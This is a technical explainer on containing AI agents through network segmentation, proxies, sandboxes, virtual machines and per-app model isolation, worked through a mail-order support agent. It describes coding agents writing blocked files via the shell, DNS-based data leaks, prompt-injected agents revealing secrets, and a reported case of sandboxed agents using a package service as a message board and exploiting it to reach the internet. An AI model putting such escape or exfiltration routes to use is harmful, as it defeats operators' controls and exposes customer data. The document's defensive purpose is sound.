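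The count doesn't measure risk, because it gives a minor mechanism the same weight as a vital one. Li and colleagues' experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are more persuasive. When a file tool blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the command shell, because the check applied only to the tool, not to the whole process. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user. The experiments tested whether the boundaries held, so they don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

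"Ring 0" in the paper's title is the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of the operating system runs. In the title, it means that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. The comparison is slightly exaggerated, since an agent on an ordinary account can't do what only an administrator can.

Pirch and colleagues also compare an agent to an operating system, rather than to an ordinary process. The model is an untrusted user, and the software around it is the kernel, the core that controls access. They studied four agents similar to OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can install new capabilities for itself. One of the four was a wrapper of the kind just described. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's context and checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text. The researchers concluded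 that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but some capabilities remain insecure by design.

Li and colleagues are less confident that the old techniques will transfer, and they identify five problems to which no operating-system defence transfers. One is that the agent writes its own audit log. The two groups also differ on coding agents. Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents from their study because they considered the agents' environments and privileges more tightly controlled, but the results from the three coding agents give some reason to doubt that.

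How much this matters depends on the agent. The support agent with narrow tools and no memory between tickets meets only one of Li and colleagues' three criteria, controlled access through tools. A sandbox and a good lookup program would prevent most of the harm it could do to the rest of the network. If the company added a command shell, long-term memory and helper agents, a sandbox alone would not be enough. The sandbox could keep the agent away from payroll, but it couldn't stop one customer's email from affecting how the agent handled the next customer's order.

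### When the principles conflict

Least privilege often makes an agent less useful. If the support agent can only see orders registered to the sender's address, it can't help someone who ordered with a work address and is writing from a personal one. Staff will have to handle those cases, and if there are many, somebody may start pasting customer emails into a personal chatbot. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. It recommends starting with a narrow purpose and expanding access as evidence grows that the limits work. The company could count the tickets the agent fails to answer each week, and add a second verified address to customer records before it considers letting the agent search by surname.

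Lampson's rule against memory has a similar drawback. An agent that remembered a customer's last three complaints would write better replies, but a malicious instruction could persist in the same memory. The lookup program could instead supply the history from the company's records, but those would still contain text that customers wrote, which could include malicious instructions.

Layered defence conflicts with simplicity. OpenAI argues that no single layer can establish that an action is safe, and a second layer can catch what the first one misses. But every layer needs rules, updates and someone who understands it. Two IT staff may maintain two controls well but six badly. A layer is worth adding if it would stop a particular harm when the others failed. Limiting outbound traffic passes this test because it still works if an attacker takes over the virtual machine. A second filter that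 scans emails for suspicious phrases probably doesn't, because wording that gets past one filter may well get past the other.

Centralising the checks creates a conflict too. A single enforcement point for every agent is easier to inspect than five separate ones, but it is the kind of common mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to minimise. Every agent stops if it fails and refuses all requests, and every agent may get too much access if someone misconfigures it. For one support agent, the lookup program can refuse requests when something goes wrong, because employees can answer the email themselves. A hospital can't treat every refusal as harmless, so it would need a manual procedure for urgent requests before relying on the same design.

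## How can an existing network limit what an agent reaches?

The support agent's machine needs to reach four destinations, but the mail-order company's network lets it connect to 399 other devices and almost any address on the internet. The hardening budget includes an internal firewall. Before it arrives, the two IT staff can start restricting these connections with the office firewall, the switches, and the firewall software that comes with the servers' operating systems.

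### Recording what the agent connects to

Before they write any rules, the staff need to know which connections the agent makes. They could record the virtual machine's traffic for two weeks, including a month-end, and note the other machine's address, the port and the amount of data for each connection. A port is a number that identifies which service on the receiving machine a connection is for. The recording should run on the server that hosts the virtual machine, because the office firewall has no record of traffic between two internal machines, and an attacker who took over the virtual machine could alter any recording made inside it.

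The list will probably have more than four entries, because operating systems also check for updates, set their clocks, and broadcast to every nearby device to find printers and other services. *Ethane* (Casado, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) describes an experimental network at Stanford University where such broadcasts made up over 90% of flows, or separate exchanges between machines. The support agent needs hardly any of this traffic, and the staff can turn most of it off.

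Somebody should give a reason for each connection before it becomes a rule. If an attacker was already using the machine during those two weeks, rules copied from the recording would let the attacker keep using it. Old rules need the same scrutiny. When Casado and colleagues pieced together their department's policy from its switch and firewall settings, they often found rules that were no longer relevant to the network.

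### A segment for one machine

Most business switches can create virtual local area networks, or VLANs. An administrator assigns each physical port on the switch to a numbered group, and the switch passes traffic directly only between ports in the same group. Traffic to another group must go through a router or firewall, which can apply rules to it.

The virtual machine has no socket of its own, so the administrator sets its group number in the software that runs it. This step is easy to forget. If they skip it and the ticketing system runs on the same server, the two can exchange data inside the server without going through a switch or firewall.

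The company could also use host firewalls, which run on the individual machines. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the host, the virtualisation platform and dedicated devices among the places to apply segmentation around small groups of machines. A host firewall on the agent's own machine is weak protection, because an attacker who takes over the machine may be able to switch it off. One on the database server would still work. But the company can't configure 399 host firewalls, and many printers don't have one. It makes sense to put the agent in its own segment first, and then add host firewalls on the servers it uses.

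### Blocking everything else, in both directions

A firewall set to default deny blocks every connection that no rule allows. The direction of a connection depends on which machine opens it, and firewalls normally let the replies back through.

Only one administrator's computer needs to open a connection to the agent's machine, for remote login. The harness fetches the mail itself, and the support team reads drafts in the ticketing system. The firewall can therefore block all other incoming connections. An attacker on the accounts laptop could then no longer try the machine's login service.

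Each rule for outgoing connections should specify the service as well as the server. The agent reads mail but never sends it, and mail servers use different ports for reading and sending. If the rule allowed both, an attacker who controlled the machine could email the orders table to any address through the company's mail server.

For the first week of the blocking rule, the staff can set the firewall to log the connections it would have blocked but let them through. They then deal with anything they forgot and turn blocking on. If something still breaks, employees can answer the emails themselves for a day.

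### Outbound traffic and name lookup

Writing a firewall rule for the model provider's interface is harder, because the interface's address may change without notice or may also serve other companies' websites. A proxy, which is a program that makes connections on behalf of other machines, avoids this problem. Many office firewalls include one.

1. The harness asks the proxy for a connection to the provider's interface, by name.
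2. The proxy compares that name with its list, which has a single entry, and refuses anything else.
3. The proxy looks up the provider's address and opens the connection.
4. The harness and the provider set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth.

The firewall blocks outbound traffic from the agent's machine that doesn't go through the proxy. The entry on the list of allowed destinations should be the interface's full name, because an entry covering every name that belongs to a large cloud company could include storage space that an attacker can rent.

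Microsoft's *Define Isolation Requirements for Agent Infrastructure* similarly recommends specifying the allowed outbound destinations and sending internet traffic through a firewall or gateway service. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* adds that the controls should be somewhere the agent can't access, which would rule out a list of permitted names in a file on the agent's own machine.

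Name lookup can leak data even when every other way out is closed. Suppose an attacker owns an internet domain and gets the agent to look up a name inside it that contains a customer's address. The company's name server has no answer stored, so it forwards the full name, including the address, to the attacker's name server. A domain name can be up to 253 characters long, so a customer's name and address totaling 80 characters fits in one lookup, even after encoding. At ten lookups a second, the agent would leak the details of 50,000 customers in less than an hour and a half.

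The support agent's machine does not need a name server. The staff can store the addresses of the three internal servers and the proxy in a file on the machine, and the proxy can look up the provider's address. The proxy must check each name against its list before looking it up, or the agent could leak data in the names it requests. With dozens of agents, these files would be tedious to maintain, and a name server that answers only for a short list of names would be better.

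### Side doors

Default deny should also keep the agent away from the management plane, but the firewall needs separate attention because its administration page may be available at the same address where the agent's machine sends all its traffic. The server that hosts the virtual machine also has an administration page. Only the administrator's computer should be able to open either page.

Machines rented from a cloud provider often have a credential service at a fixed local address, which gives temporary keys to programs on the machine that request them. The provider's equipment answers these requests, so they never pass through the customer's network firewall. If the company moved the harness to a rented machine, it should turn this service off or block access to it, and give the machine's cloud account as few permissions as possible.

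Agents can also get around network rules through shared services. One example is a software mirror, a local server that supplies copies of public software packages so that machines without internet access can install them. The mirror itself usually has internet access. OpenAI gave some sandboxes no internet connection but let them use an internally hosted package service called Artifactory. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents used that service as a message board and later exploited an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

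The support agent doesn't need a mirror, because the staff can install its software on a fresh copy of the virtual machine once a week, test it, and swap it in. If an agent that writes code needs to install packages while it works, the mirror should have its own segment and a short list of outside destinations. Agents should be able to download from it but not upload to it. Backup servers, log collectors and shared drives need the same treatment, because each accepts data from one machine and may pass it to another.

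### The resulting rules

This is the complete table for the support agent, assuming the lookup program from the last section runs on the orders server. The firewall uses the first rule that matches.

| From | To | Purpose | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine | Mail server | Reading mail | Allow |
| Agent's machine | Orders server | Lookup program only | Allow |
| Agent's machine | Ticketing system | Cases and drafts | Allow |
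| Agent's machine | Proxy | Requests for outside connections | Allow |
| Proxy | Company's name server | Finding the model provider's address | Allow |
| Proxy | Model provider's interface | Using the model | Allow |
| Administrator's computer | Agent's machine | Remote login | Allow |
| Agent's machine | Anything else | Any | Block and log |
| Proxy | Anything else, inside or outside | Any | Block and log |
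| Anything else | Agent's machine | Any | Block and log |

Before the change, the agent's machine could try to connect to 399 other devices and the whole internet. Afterwards, it can reach only three internal services and one outside service. The proxy adds one more internal address, but it connects only to the provider. The number of devices that can open a connection to the agent's machine also falls, from 399 to one.

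These counts overstate the improvement because the remaining services hold the customers' messages and orders, which most attackers would want. Like a separate network, the table does little against someone who can only send email. It helps much more if an attacker takes over the machine or the agent has a command tool. It also doesn't restrict the other 399 devices, so the accounts laptop can still contact the orders database directly until the company divides the rest of the network or sets up the database server's host firewall.

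### Networks that start closed

The internet's original design let any machine send data to any other, and firewalls came later. *Off by Default!* (Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues, 2005) proposed reversing this default. A router would forward data from machine A to machine B only if B had told the network that it accepted data from A. B could open a port to everyone, open it to listed senders, or shut out listed senders. A machine that only received replies to its own requests could stay closed to all other traffic.

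Storing all those permissions was the hard part. The researchers suggested that routers keep compact summaries, which might show a closed machine as open but never the reverse. Some unwanted traffic would therefore travel part of the way before a router closer to the destination dropped it.

Requiring the receiver's permission protects the orders database well, but it doesn't prevent leaks, because an attacker can set their own server to accept connections from anyone. Stopping stolen data from leaving requires someone other than the sender and the receiver to control the connection. Ballani and colleagues acknowledged that access control isn't enough on its own, since a public server often can't distinguish an attack from legitimate traffic. A mailbox that accepts email from any customer has the same problem.

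*SANE* (Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) used a central controller to decide which services each user in an organisation could reach. A computer on a SANE network could at first contact only the controller. The user logged in and asked for a service by name, and the controller checked whether that user had permission. If so, it returned an encrypted route that expired after a few minutes. Each switch could decrypt only its own part of the route, and dropped any data that arrived without a valid route.

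SANE combined name lookup and permission in one step, so a user couldn't even find a service without the right to view it. Casado and colleagues thought such strict control was practical because most office machines contact only a "predictable handful" of local services. The support agent, with its four destinations, fits that description better than most employees do. The researchers ran SANE on seven workstations for a month, but an organisation would have had to replace its entire network to use the full version.

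Ethane kept the central controller and worked with ordinary computers and existing switches. When a switch received the first data of a new flow, it sent a request to the controller. If the controller allowed the flow, it added an entry to each switch on the route, and the switches forwarded the rest of the data without contacting it again. After four months, the Stanford network had 19 Ethane switches and about 300 machines, and its policy file was 132 lines long. The controller ran on one ordinary PC and approved flows in under 1.5 milliseconds, even at 11,000 requests a second, far above the network's peak of 750.

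*Rethinking enterprise network control*, by Casado, Freedman and colleagues, also reports running Ethane at a business with 30 machines, so the approach isn't only for universities. These trials show that central checks can be fast, but they don't show how people get on with default deny, including how often it would block legitimate work. The example policy in the 2007 paper, adapted from the one at Stanford, ends with a rule that allows all traffic the earlier rules don't mention.

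### A sidecar beside each agent

Firewall rules can stop the support agent from contacting a stranger's server, but not from putting the wrong customer's address in a draft. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (August 2026), Tran, Dhesi and colleagues at the University of Chicago try to handle both cases with a proposal that draws on all three earlier designs.

Each agent gets a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to do outside itself, including tool calls, file access and messages to other agents. A control plane, which the agents can't reach, holds the organisation's policies and sends them to the sidecars. It takes no part in individual decisions. A request goes through these steps:

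1. The sidecar intercepts the request before anything happens.
2. A classifier considers the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk, and chooses how to check the request.
3. If a fixed rule can settle the matter, a rule engine applies it. Such rules include permitted tools, permitted destinations and limits on the number of requests.
4. If the answer depends on context, a second engine gathers information about the task, the user's intent and the agent's recent actions, and compares the request with the policy.
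5. The sidecar allows the request, redacts part of it, denies it, or escalates it to a person. It also records the decision.

A fixed rule would allow the support agent to look up order 48213 but not to connect to an unknown server. The sidecar might redact the customer's phone number before the order record goes to the model provider. If a draft contained the address of someone other than the customer, the sidecar could escalate the draft to a supervisor.

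The sidecar can only redact text it can read, so the harness would have to send it requests unencrypted, or in a form it can decrypt, and let it make the secure connection to the provider. The sidecar would then handle every customer record the agent uses, so it would need at least as much protection as the agent.

Tran and colleagues take their idea of context from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her theory of *contextual integrity*, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, medical details may belong in a health application but not in a restaurant booking. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into a function that takes the sender, recipient, task and data labels as input and runs each time data is passed on.

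Agents would also start with no permission to send data anywhere. For each task, the control plane would grant permissions that the agent can't forge, each specifying a destination, a type of data and a purpose. These permissions resemble SANE's expiring routes, but add the purpose.

The context-aware part is the least convincing. Tran and colleagues criticise other defences for relying on a language model to apply norms, because the result is only probable. Yet their own control plane distributes a list of "approved models for semantic evaluation". If the second engine uses a model to judge the user's intent, its answers will be only probable too, though it would still be harder to manipulate than the agent because it is separate and has a narrower job. The fixed rules are the part an organisation can rely on, and the mail-order company gets many of them from its firewall, proxy and lookup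 program.

### The end-to-end objection

Putting these checks in the network seems to go against a well-known principle of network design. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that the network can't by itself provide a function that works completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at each end, although an incomplete version may improve performance.

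The best example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" comes from MIT. A network there checked data for errors each time it crossed a link, so programmers assumed that their files would arrive intact. But the checks did not cover data held in the memory of the computers joining the links, and one of those computers had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. The fault gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts. Comparing the whole file at both ends would have caught the fault.

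The same reasoning seems to count against a sidecar. Whether a customer's address belongs in a draft depends on the conversation and the task, which are available to the agent but not to the network.

Tran and colleagues reply that the principle favours the endpoint only if the endpoint can do the job completely. An agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks, so the check has to be outside the agent. The 1984 paper partly supports them, since Saltzer and colleagues accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately sending out information. They treated this as a different requirement from checking whether a user has a right to particular data.

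That distinction seems right for agents too. The reply succeeds for limits on destinations, because the network can enforce them without understanding the task. It is weaker for judgments about content, because the sidecar needs information about the task and may have to get it from the agent. The lookup program on the orders server is also an endpoint. It has the record of who owns each order, and a malicious email can't rewrite its code, so the ownership check belongs there, as the end-to-end argument implies.

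Tran and colleagues state several limits themselves:

- An attacker may manipulate the context that the agent supplies, and so get the sidecar to approve something it should refuse.
- Once data leaves the organisation, the sidecar can't control what an outside service does with it.
- The sidecar checks what the agent sends but not what it receives, so it would not filter a malicious email on arrival. Filtering incoming content is harder because the sender can withhold or fake the information needed for the check.
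- Fixed rules suit a known set of agents. Agents often start helper agents or use new tools while they run, and the design doesn't yet handle this well.
- An agent's role may change during a task, and frequent reassessment takes time and computing power.

The researchers call the architecture a reference design and report no measurements of its speed, accuracy or resistance to attack. An organisation couldn't use the paper to estimate how many drafts a sidecar would wrongly block.

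### What the traffic doesn't reveal

A firewall can record the address, port, time and size of an encrypted connection, and the proxy can add the name of the destination, but neither can read the content. In their logs, a request about one late parcel might differ from a request containing 20 customers' addresses only in size, and long conversations with the model also produce large requests.

Some proxies can decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The agent's machine then has to trust a certificate from the company, and an attacker who took over the proxy could read all the traffic it decrypts. Such a proxy could look for card numbers, which have a recognisable format, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether an address belonged to the right customer.

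An attacker can also misuse a permitted destination. An attacker who could run commands on the agent's machine might send the orders to the same model provider under the attacker's own account, and the proxy would log the usual name. The port doesn't reliably show a connection's purpose either. In discussing Ethane, Casado and colleagues point out that two cooperating programs can use any port, and that legitimate programs often run other traffic through the port for web pages. Permitted machines can also relay data. If the agent can contact the ticketing system, and the ticketing system can contact payroll, a flaw in the ticketing system could let the agent reach payroll without breaking any rule in the table.

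If several agents share one machine, the firewall has one address for all of them. In Ethane, when several users logged in to the same computer, the controller couldn't tell their traffic apart, so it applied the least restrictive of their permissions to all of them. Under the same rule, a support agent sharing a machine with a billing agent would effectively get billing's network access.

The simplest remedy is one virtual machine and one address for each agent. Larger organisations can give each agent a *workload identity*, a verifiable identity for a running program. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that issues each agent a certificate when it starts and deletes its identity when it stops. The agent must present the certificate to open a connection, so every internal service can identify the agent, and the platform blocks connections that no policy permits. Benkovich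 and Valkov work for the company that makes the platform and report no performance measurements. The platform also requires Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, which is a lot for two IT staff to take on for a single support agent.

### Measured benefits and old equipment

Independent figures on how much segmentation helps, or what it costs, are hard to find. CISA (2025) states that microsegmentation reduces the attack surface and limits lateral movement. This follows from how microsegmentation works, but it doesn't show how many incidents would be prevented. Ethane's timings come from its own designers and measure only speed. Microsoft rates the effort of defining isolation requirements for agents as medium and the effect on users as low, but the low rating assumes that the standards apply to new systems. The mail-order company is changing a network that people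 already use, so it should expect more disruption.

The most useful evidence comes from NVIDIA's red team, which tried to break in. When outbound limits were in place, the testers had to work entirely through the agent, keeping it cooperative, getting past its output filters and restarting sessions when it began to refuse. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, though NVIDIA gives no figures. The limits didn't protect passwords that the agent could read, because the testers got it to reveal them in the chat. With the support agent, an attacker would use the draft reply instead.

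Some old equipment can't enforce the rules. The cheapest switches have no settings, so all devices plugged into one can contact each other. Older firewalls may filter by address but not by name, so the company has to run the proxy on a separate machine. An old server may have no usable host firewall, or its supplier may refuse to support it if anyone changes its settings.

Software can also fake the hardware address that every network card has. According to Casado and colleagues, a switch can drop data with the wrong hardware address if only one machine is plugged into each socket. If several machines share a socket, one can impersonate another unless they prove their identity in a stronger way. Virtual machines on one server normally share a socket, so the software that runs them has to block false addresses.

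The company may be able to isolate the agent without replacing its old switches. If the server and the office firewall each have a spare network port, staff can connect them with a cable reserved for the agent's virtual machine. All the agent's traffic then passes through the firewall, and the switches don't need to support VLANs. The firewall must be fast enough for the extra traffic, which should be modest for an agent that handles text. The accounts laptop and the orders server would still be on the same old switch, so the company would need either a host firewall on the orders server or a newer switch to separate them.

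## How can agents share machines with other work?

Firewall rules control traffic between machines, but they don't separate programs running on the same server. The server that hosts the support agent's virtual machine also runs payroll. If an attacker makes the agent run harmful commands, something on that server has to keep those commands away from the payroll files and the memory payroll needs.

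### What Linux can restrict

Suppose the server runs Linux. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disks, memory and network cards. A program that wants to read a file or open a connection has to ask the kernel through a system call, and the kernel normally decides by checking which account the program runs under. Linux has three further ways to restrict a program:

- Namespaces limit what a program can see. In its own namespaces, the agent would find only its own files, processes and network connections. Payroll would still be running, but the agent couldn't see it.
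- Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of programs can use.
- System-call filters limit what a program can ask the kernel to do. The agent never needs to set the server's clock, for example, so a filter can refuse that call. An attacker then can't exploit a flaw in the kernel code behind it.

### From an ordinary process to a virtual machine

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent as an ordinary process under its own account, on the same server as the payroll software. Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, compares the options for small research groups and points out that such an account can read any file whose permissions allow it. If someone in finance exports the payroll table to a folder that every account can read, the agent can read it, even if the software has no flaws. A kernel flaw could also give the agent control of the whole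 server.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in its own namespaces, usually with a control group and a system-call filter. An agent in a container would no longer see the exported payroll table. But containers share the server's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them. For two IT staff, a configuration mistake is probably the greater danger. Nagashima warns that a container can expose the server if given access to the server's folders or to the control socket of Docker, a widely used container program.

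gVisor, developed by Google, adds an intercepting layer. Its main component, Sentry, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls. An attacker would usually need one flaw to take over Sentry and another to get from Sentry into the real kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this isolation below that of a full virtual machine, because Sentry still relies on the server's operating system. Some programs also won't run, because gVisor doesn't support every system call.

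A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent's kernel, they control only the agent's virtual machine. To reach payroll on the same server, they would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of those devices removed, so it has less to attack and starts faster. According to *Tide* (2026), microVMs such as Firecracker are now the usual choice on platforms that run agents for many customers.

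A virtual machine protects the server from the agent, but anyone with administrator rights on the server can still read the agent's memory, including its passwords. If payroll runs directly on the server, an attacker could gain those rights through payroll. The company should therefore move payroll to a second virtual machine and run only the hypervisor and its administration tools directly on the server.

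Convenience features such as shared folders and clipboards can also weaken the virtual machine's boundary. Nagashima's setup has no shared folders, but it keeps a shared clipboard so that users can copy login links out of the virtual machine. The support agent doesn't need shared folders or a shared clipboard.

### What each arrangement costs

Published measurements come from different machines and workloads, so only large differences between them mean much. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed a trivial command under Docker and under their own tool, which restricts an ordinary process without administrator rights. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) compares several systems, but its purpose is to present a competing one, Edera. *Nexus* (2026) compares the same program with and without a container. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives figures for gVisor in a healthcare deployment, and *The Computer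 System Trail* (2026) gives figures for Firecracker.

| Arrangement | What the figure covers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Running a trivial command | About 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Container | Running the same command | About 44 times as long | Wang and Zheng |
| Container | Start-up | 0.57 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Container | Extra time per request | 0.026–1.187 ms | *Nexus* |
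| gVisor | Start-up | 0.68 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| gVisor | Extra time per new connection | 2–5 ms | *Caging the Agents* |
| gVisor | Extra time for sequential file reads | 20–40% | *Caging the Agents* |
| Firecracker microVM | Start-up | 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Firecracker microVM | Boot | About 0.125 s | *The Computer System Trail* |

The two Firecracker figures differ almost twentyfold, probably because they cover different parts of the start-up. Even the longer time hardly matters for the support agent, because a model takes 0.5 to 3 seconds to respond, according to *Caging the Agents*, and customers expect to wait much longer than that for an email. The company can therefore start a fresh virtual machine for every ticket.

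Start-up time matters more for a coding agent. If it ran 30 short commands a minute, each in a new container, it would spend about eight seconds of every minute waiting for them to start. It is better to keep one virtual machine running and start each command inside it as a restricted process.

Loading software can take longer than starting any of these environments. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three data-analysis packages on a machine that had no stored copy of it. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Restoring a saved sandbox with one of the packages already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The company should keep a clean copy of the agent's machine on the server, saved before the agent has read any email.

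Virtual machines add more overhead in memory than in time. *Nexus* found no clear memory difference between a container and an ordinary process, but a virtual machine also has to keep a kernel and system services in memory. Firecracker's widely quoted overhead of 3 MB per machine excludes these. Virtual machines may also keep memory that their programs no longer use. *ParaCell* (2026) tested an existing method of returning this memory to the server and found that machines running agent tasks still held, on average, 15.9% to 35.8% more memory than they were using.

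### Why a harness is not a sandbox

A harness can inspect a tool call before it runs and block it if, for example, it would write outside the agent's folder. But the call may start a script that starts another program, and the harness has no control over what that program does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process regardless of how it started.

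The harness may also run with the same privileges as the tools it is supposed to control. Pirch and colleagues warn that a malicious extension could change the list of folders the system searches for programs, so that a call to a trusted tool runs a substitute.

Operators have to limit an agent's access to files as well as to the network, because other programs may act on the files it writes. Suppose the agent's virtual machine shares a folder with the server, and the nightly backup job reads its settings from that folder. The firewall blocks the agent from contacting unknown addresses, but it doesn't block the backup job. An attacker who controls the agent could change the backup destination without the agent's machine breaking a firewall rule, and that night the backup job would send the payroll files to the attacker.

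NVIDIA gives similar examples from developers' computers. Some files run automatically whenever someone opens a command window, and settings files for common tools can redirect data to another address. An agent's own configuration may include hooks, commands that run when a particular event occurs, often outside the sandbox. An attacker who adds a malicious hook to a shared code repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA therefore wants configuration files protected even inside the agent's workspace. A person should have to edit them directly, with no option to approve a change the agent proposes.

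The guide has three required controls and six recommended ones.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block outbound connections except to known destinations | Required | The existing firewall and proxy rules |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | One working folder |
| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Required | Read-only instructions, tool list and harness settings |
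| Prevent reads outside the workspace | Recommended | No access to the shared drive |
| Sandbox the whole application and everything it starts | Recommended | The entire harness inside the virtual machine |
| Use virtualisation to separate the kernels | Recommended | Already in place |
| Require fresh approval for every exception | Recommended | No exceptions |
| Keep secrets out of the agent's environment | Recommended | The lookup program holds the database password |
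| Stop code and secrets from building up in the sandbox | Recommended | A clean machine for each ticket |

The guide requires file limits but only recommends a separate kernel. This ranking comes from the experience of NVIDIA's red team, and the guide gives no figures to support it. It still seems right for this company, because a virtual machine with a writable shared folder could protect payroll less well than a container without one.

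Human approval works less well for the support agent. NVIDIA wrote the guide mainly for coding agents, whose users are usually at the keyboard, and warns that even those users may start approving requests out of habit. Nobody watches the support agent's machine, so it should refuse these requests automatically.

### Separate containers for tools and secrets

An agent and its tools can run in separate containers. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes systems that keep the tools in different containers from the software that coordinates them. Agyn, the agent platform that Benkovich and Valkov describe, also uses this separation to protect secrets.

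If the mail-order company used Agyn, a customer's message would start a pod, a group of containers that run together. The main container would hold the agent process. Each tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent, would have a container of its own. A lookup of order 48213 would go as follows:

1. The platform puts the database password in the order tool's container and nowhere else.
2. The agent asks the order tool for order 48213 over the loopback interface, a connection that never leaves the pod.
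3. The order tool logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the result.
4. If no activity follows for five minutes, the platform stops the pod.

The containers have separate files and process lists, so an attacker who could run any command in the agent's container would still not find the password, and one who took over the ticketing tool couldn't read the order tool's files. But an attacker could still request anything the order tool will return. The containers in a pod also share the loopback interface, so a compromised tool might send requests to the others unless they check who is calling.

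Agyn's design leaves the choice of stronger isolation, such as gVisor or a microVM, to whoever configures the machines that run the pods. The agent's saved files also remain after a pod stops, so a malicious file could remain too. Benkovich and Valkov report no security tests. The mail-order company already has the most useful part of the design, since its lookup program keeps the database password on the orders server. The company could protect the mail and ticketing passwords in a similar way by putting each in its own small container inside the agent's virtual machine.

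### A separate model for each app

In Agyn, one model still reads the results from every tool, so a malicious email can influence what the agent does with the order database. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, went further and gave each third-party app its own model instance and memory, in an isolated process called a spoke. A central hub connects the spokes. Suppose a user asks the system to email a report from a cloud drive:

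1. The hub chooses the email app, starts its spoke and passes on only the data it needs.
2. The email spoke works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for that function. It doesn't learn which app will provide it.
3. The hub returns a fixed format for the request. The spoke fills it in, and the hub asks the user's permission before relaying it to the cloud-drive spoke.
4. The file comes back through the hub, again with the user's permission.
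5. The user approves the email before the app sends it.

Ordinary code handles the messages between hub and spokes, so a hidden instruction can't change where they go. A text field can still contain a hidden instruction, so the user has to check the messages.

Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which isolates apps from one another, with 1,598 attacks that tried to control another app or steal data. In a similar system without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and every request carried a warning. The protection depends on people reading the warnings, and the tests don't show how many would approve the requests anyway. IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as accurately as the system without isolation, but more slowly.

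| Type of request | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of requests. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, it cost 1.85 times as much to run. The tests used GPT-4, and newer models are faster and cheaper, so the times in seconds are out of date. The ratios may have changed less, because nearly all the delay came from extra planning and memory retrieval. Separating models can add seconds or minutes to a request, while a container adds about a millisecond.

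The study did not cover attacks within a single app. For the support agent, this excludes a malicious email that causes the mail-reading model to write a misleading draft. The design would be more useful if the company added a billing tool and wanted to keep emails from influencing it.

Wang and Zheng's tool divides a task with less overhead by running each stage with different permissions. The program that opens customers' PDF attachments, for example, could run with no network access and no files except the attachment, so a flaw in the program would expose very little. The text it extracts could still contain a hidden instruction, because the tool restricts what each stage can do but not what that stage passes on.

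### Shared accelerators and model servers

The mail-order company rents its model, so it relies on the provider to separate it from other customers. An organisation that runs its own model has to arrange that separation itself. An accelerator has its own memory, which holds the model and the conversations in progress. If programs simply take turns on the accelerator, one may use up the memory that another needs. If nothing clears the memory between jobs, the next program may be able to read what the last one left behind.

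Some accelerators can divide their memory and processing into fixed partitions. This protects each program's share but wastes capacity, because a busy program can't use an idle partition's share. A model also has to fit in its partition. Dividing 80 GB of memory into four equal partitions leaves 20 GB in each, too little for a model that needs 40 GB.

Partitions don't separate agents that use the same model server, a program that keeps one copy of the model and answers requests from all of them. Many model servers save time by storing their work on the opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt starts with the same words. An attacker who can use the server can send a guess at another agent's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent the same text. The guess has to match from the first word, so the attacker can't test a guess at a customer's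 address without knowing the company's instructions that come before it in the prompt.

Giving each agent or customer a separate store prevents this leak, but the server then repeats some work. The company's instructions are the same for every ticket and shouldn't be secret, so the server could safely share its work on them and keep the rest separate.

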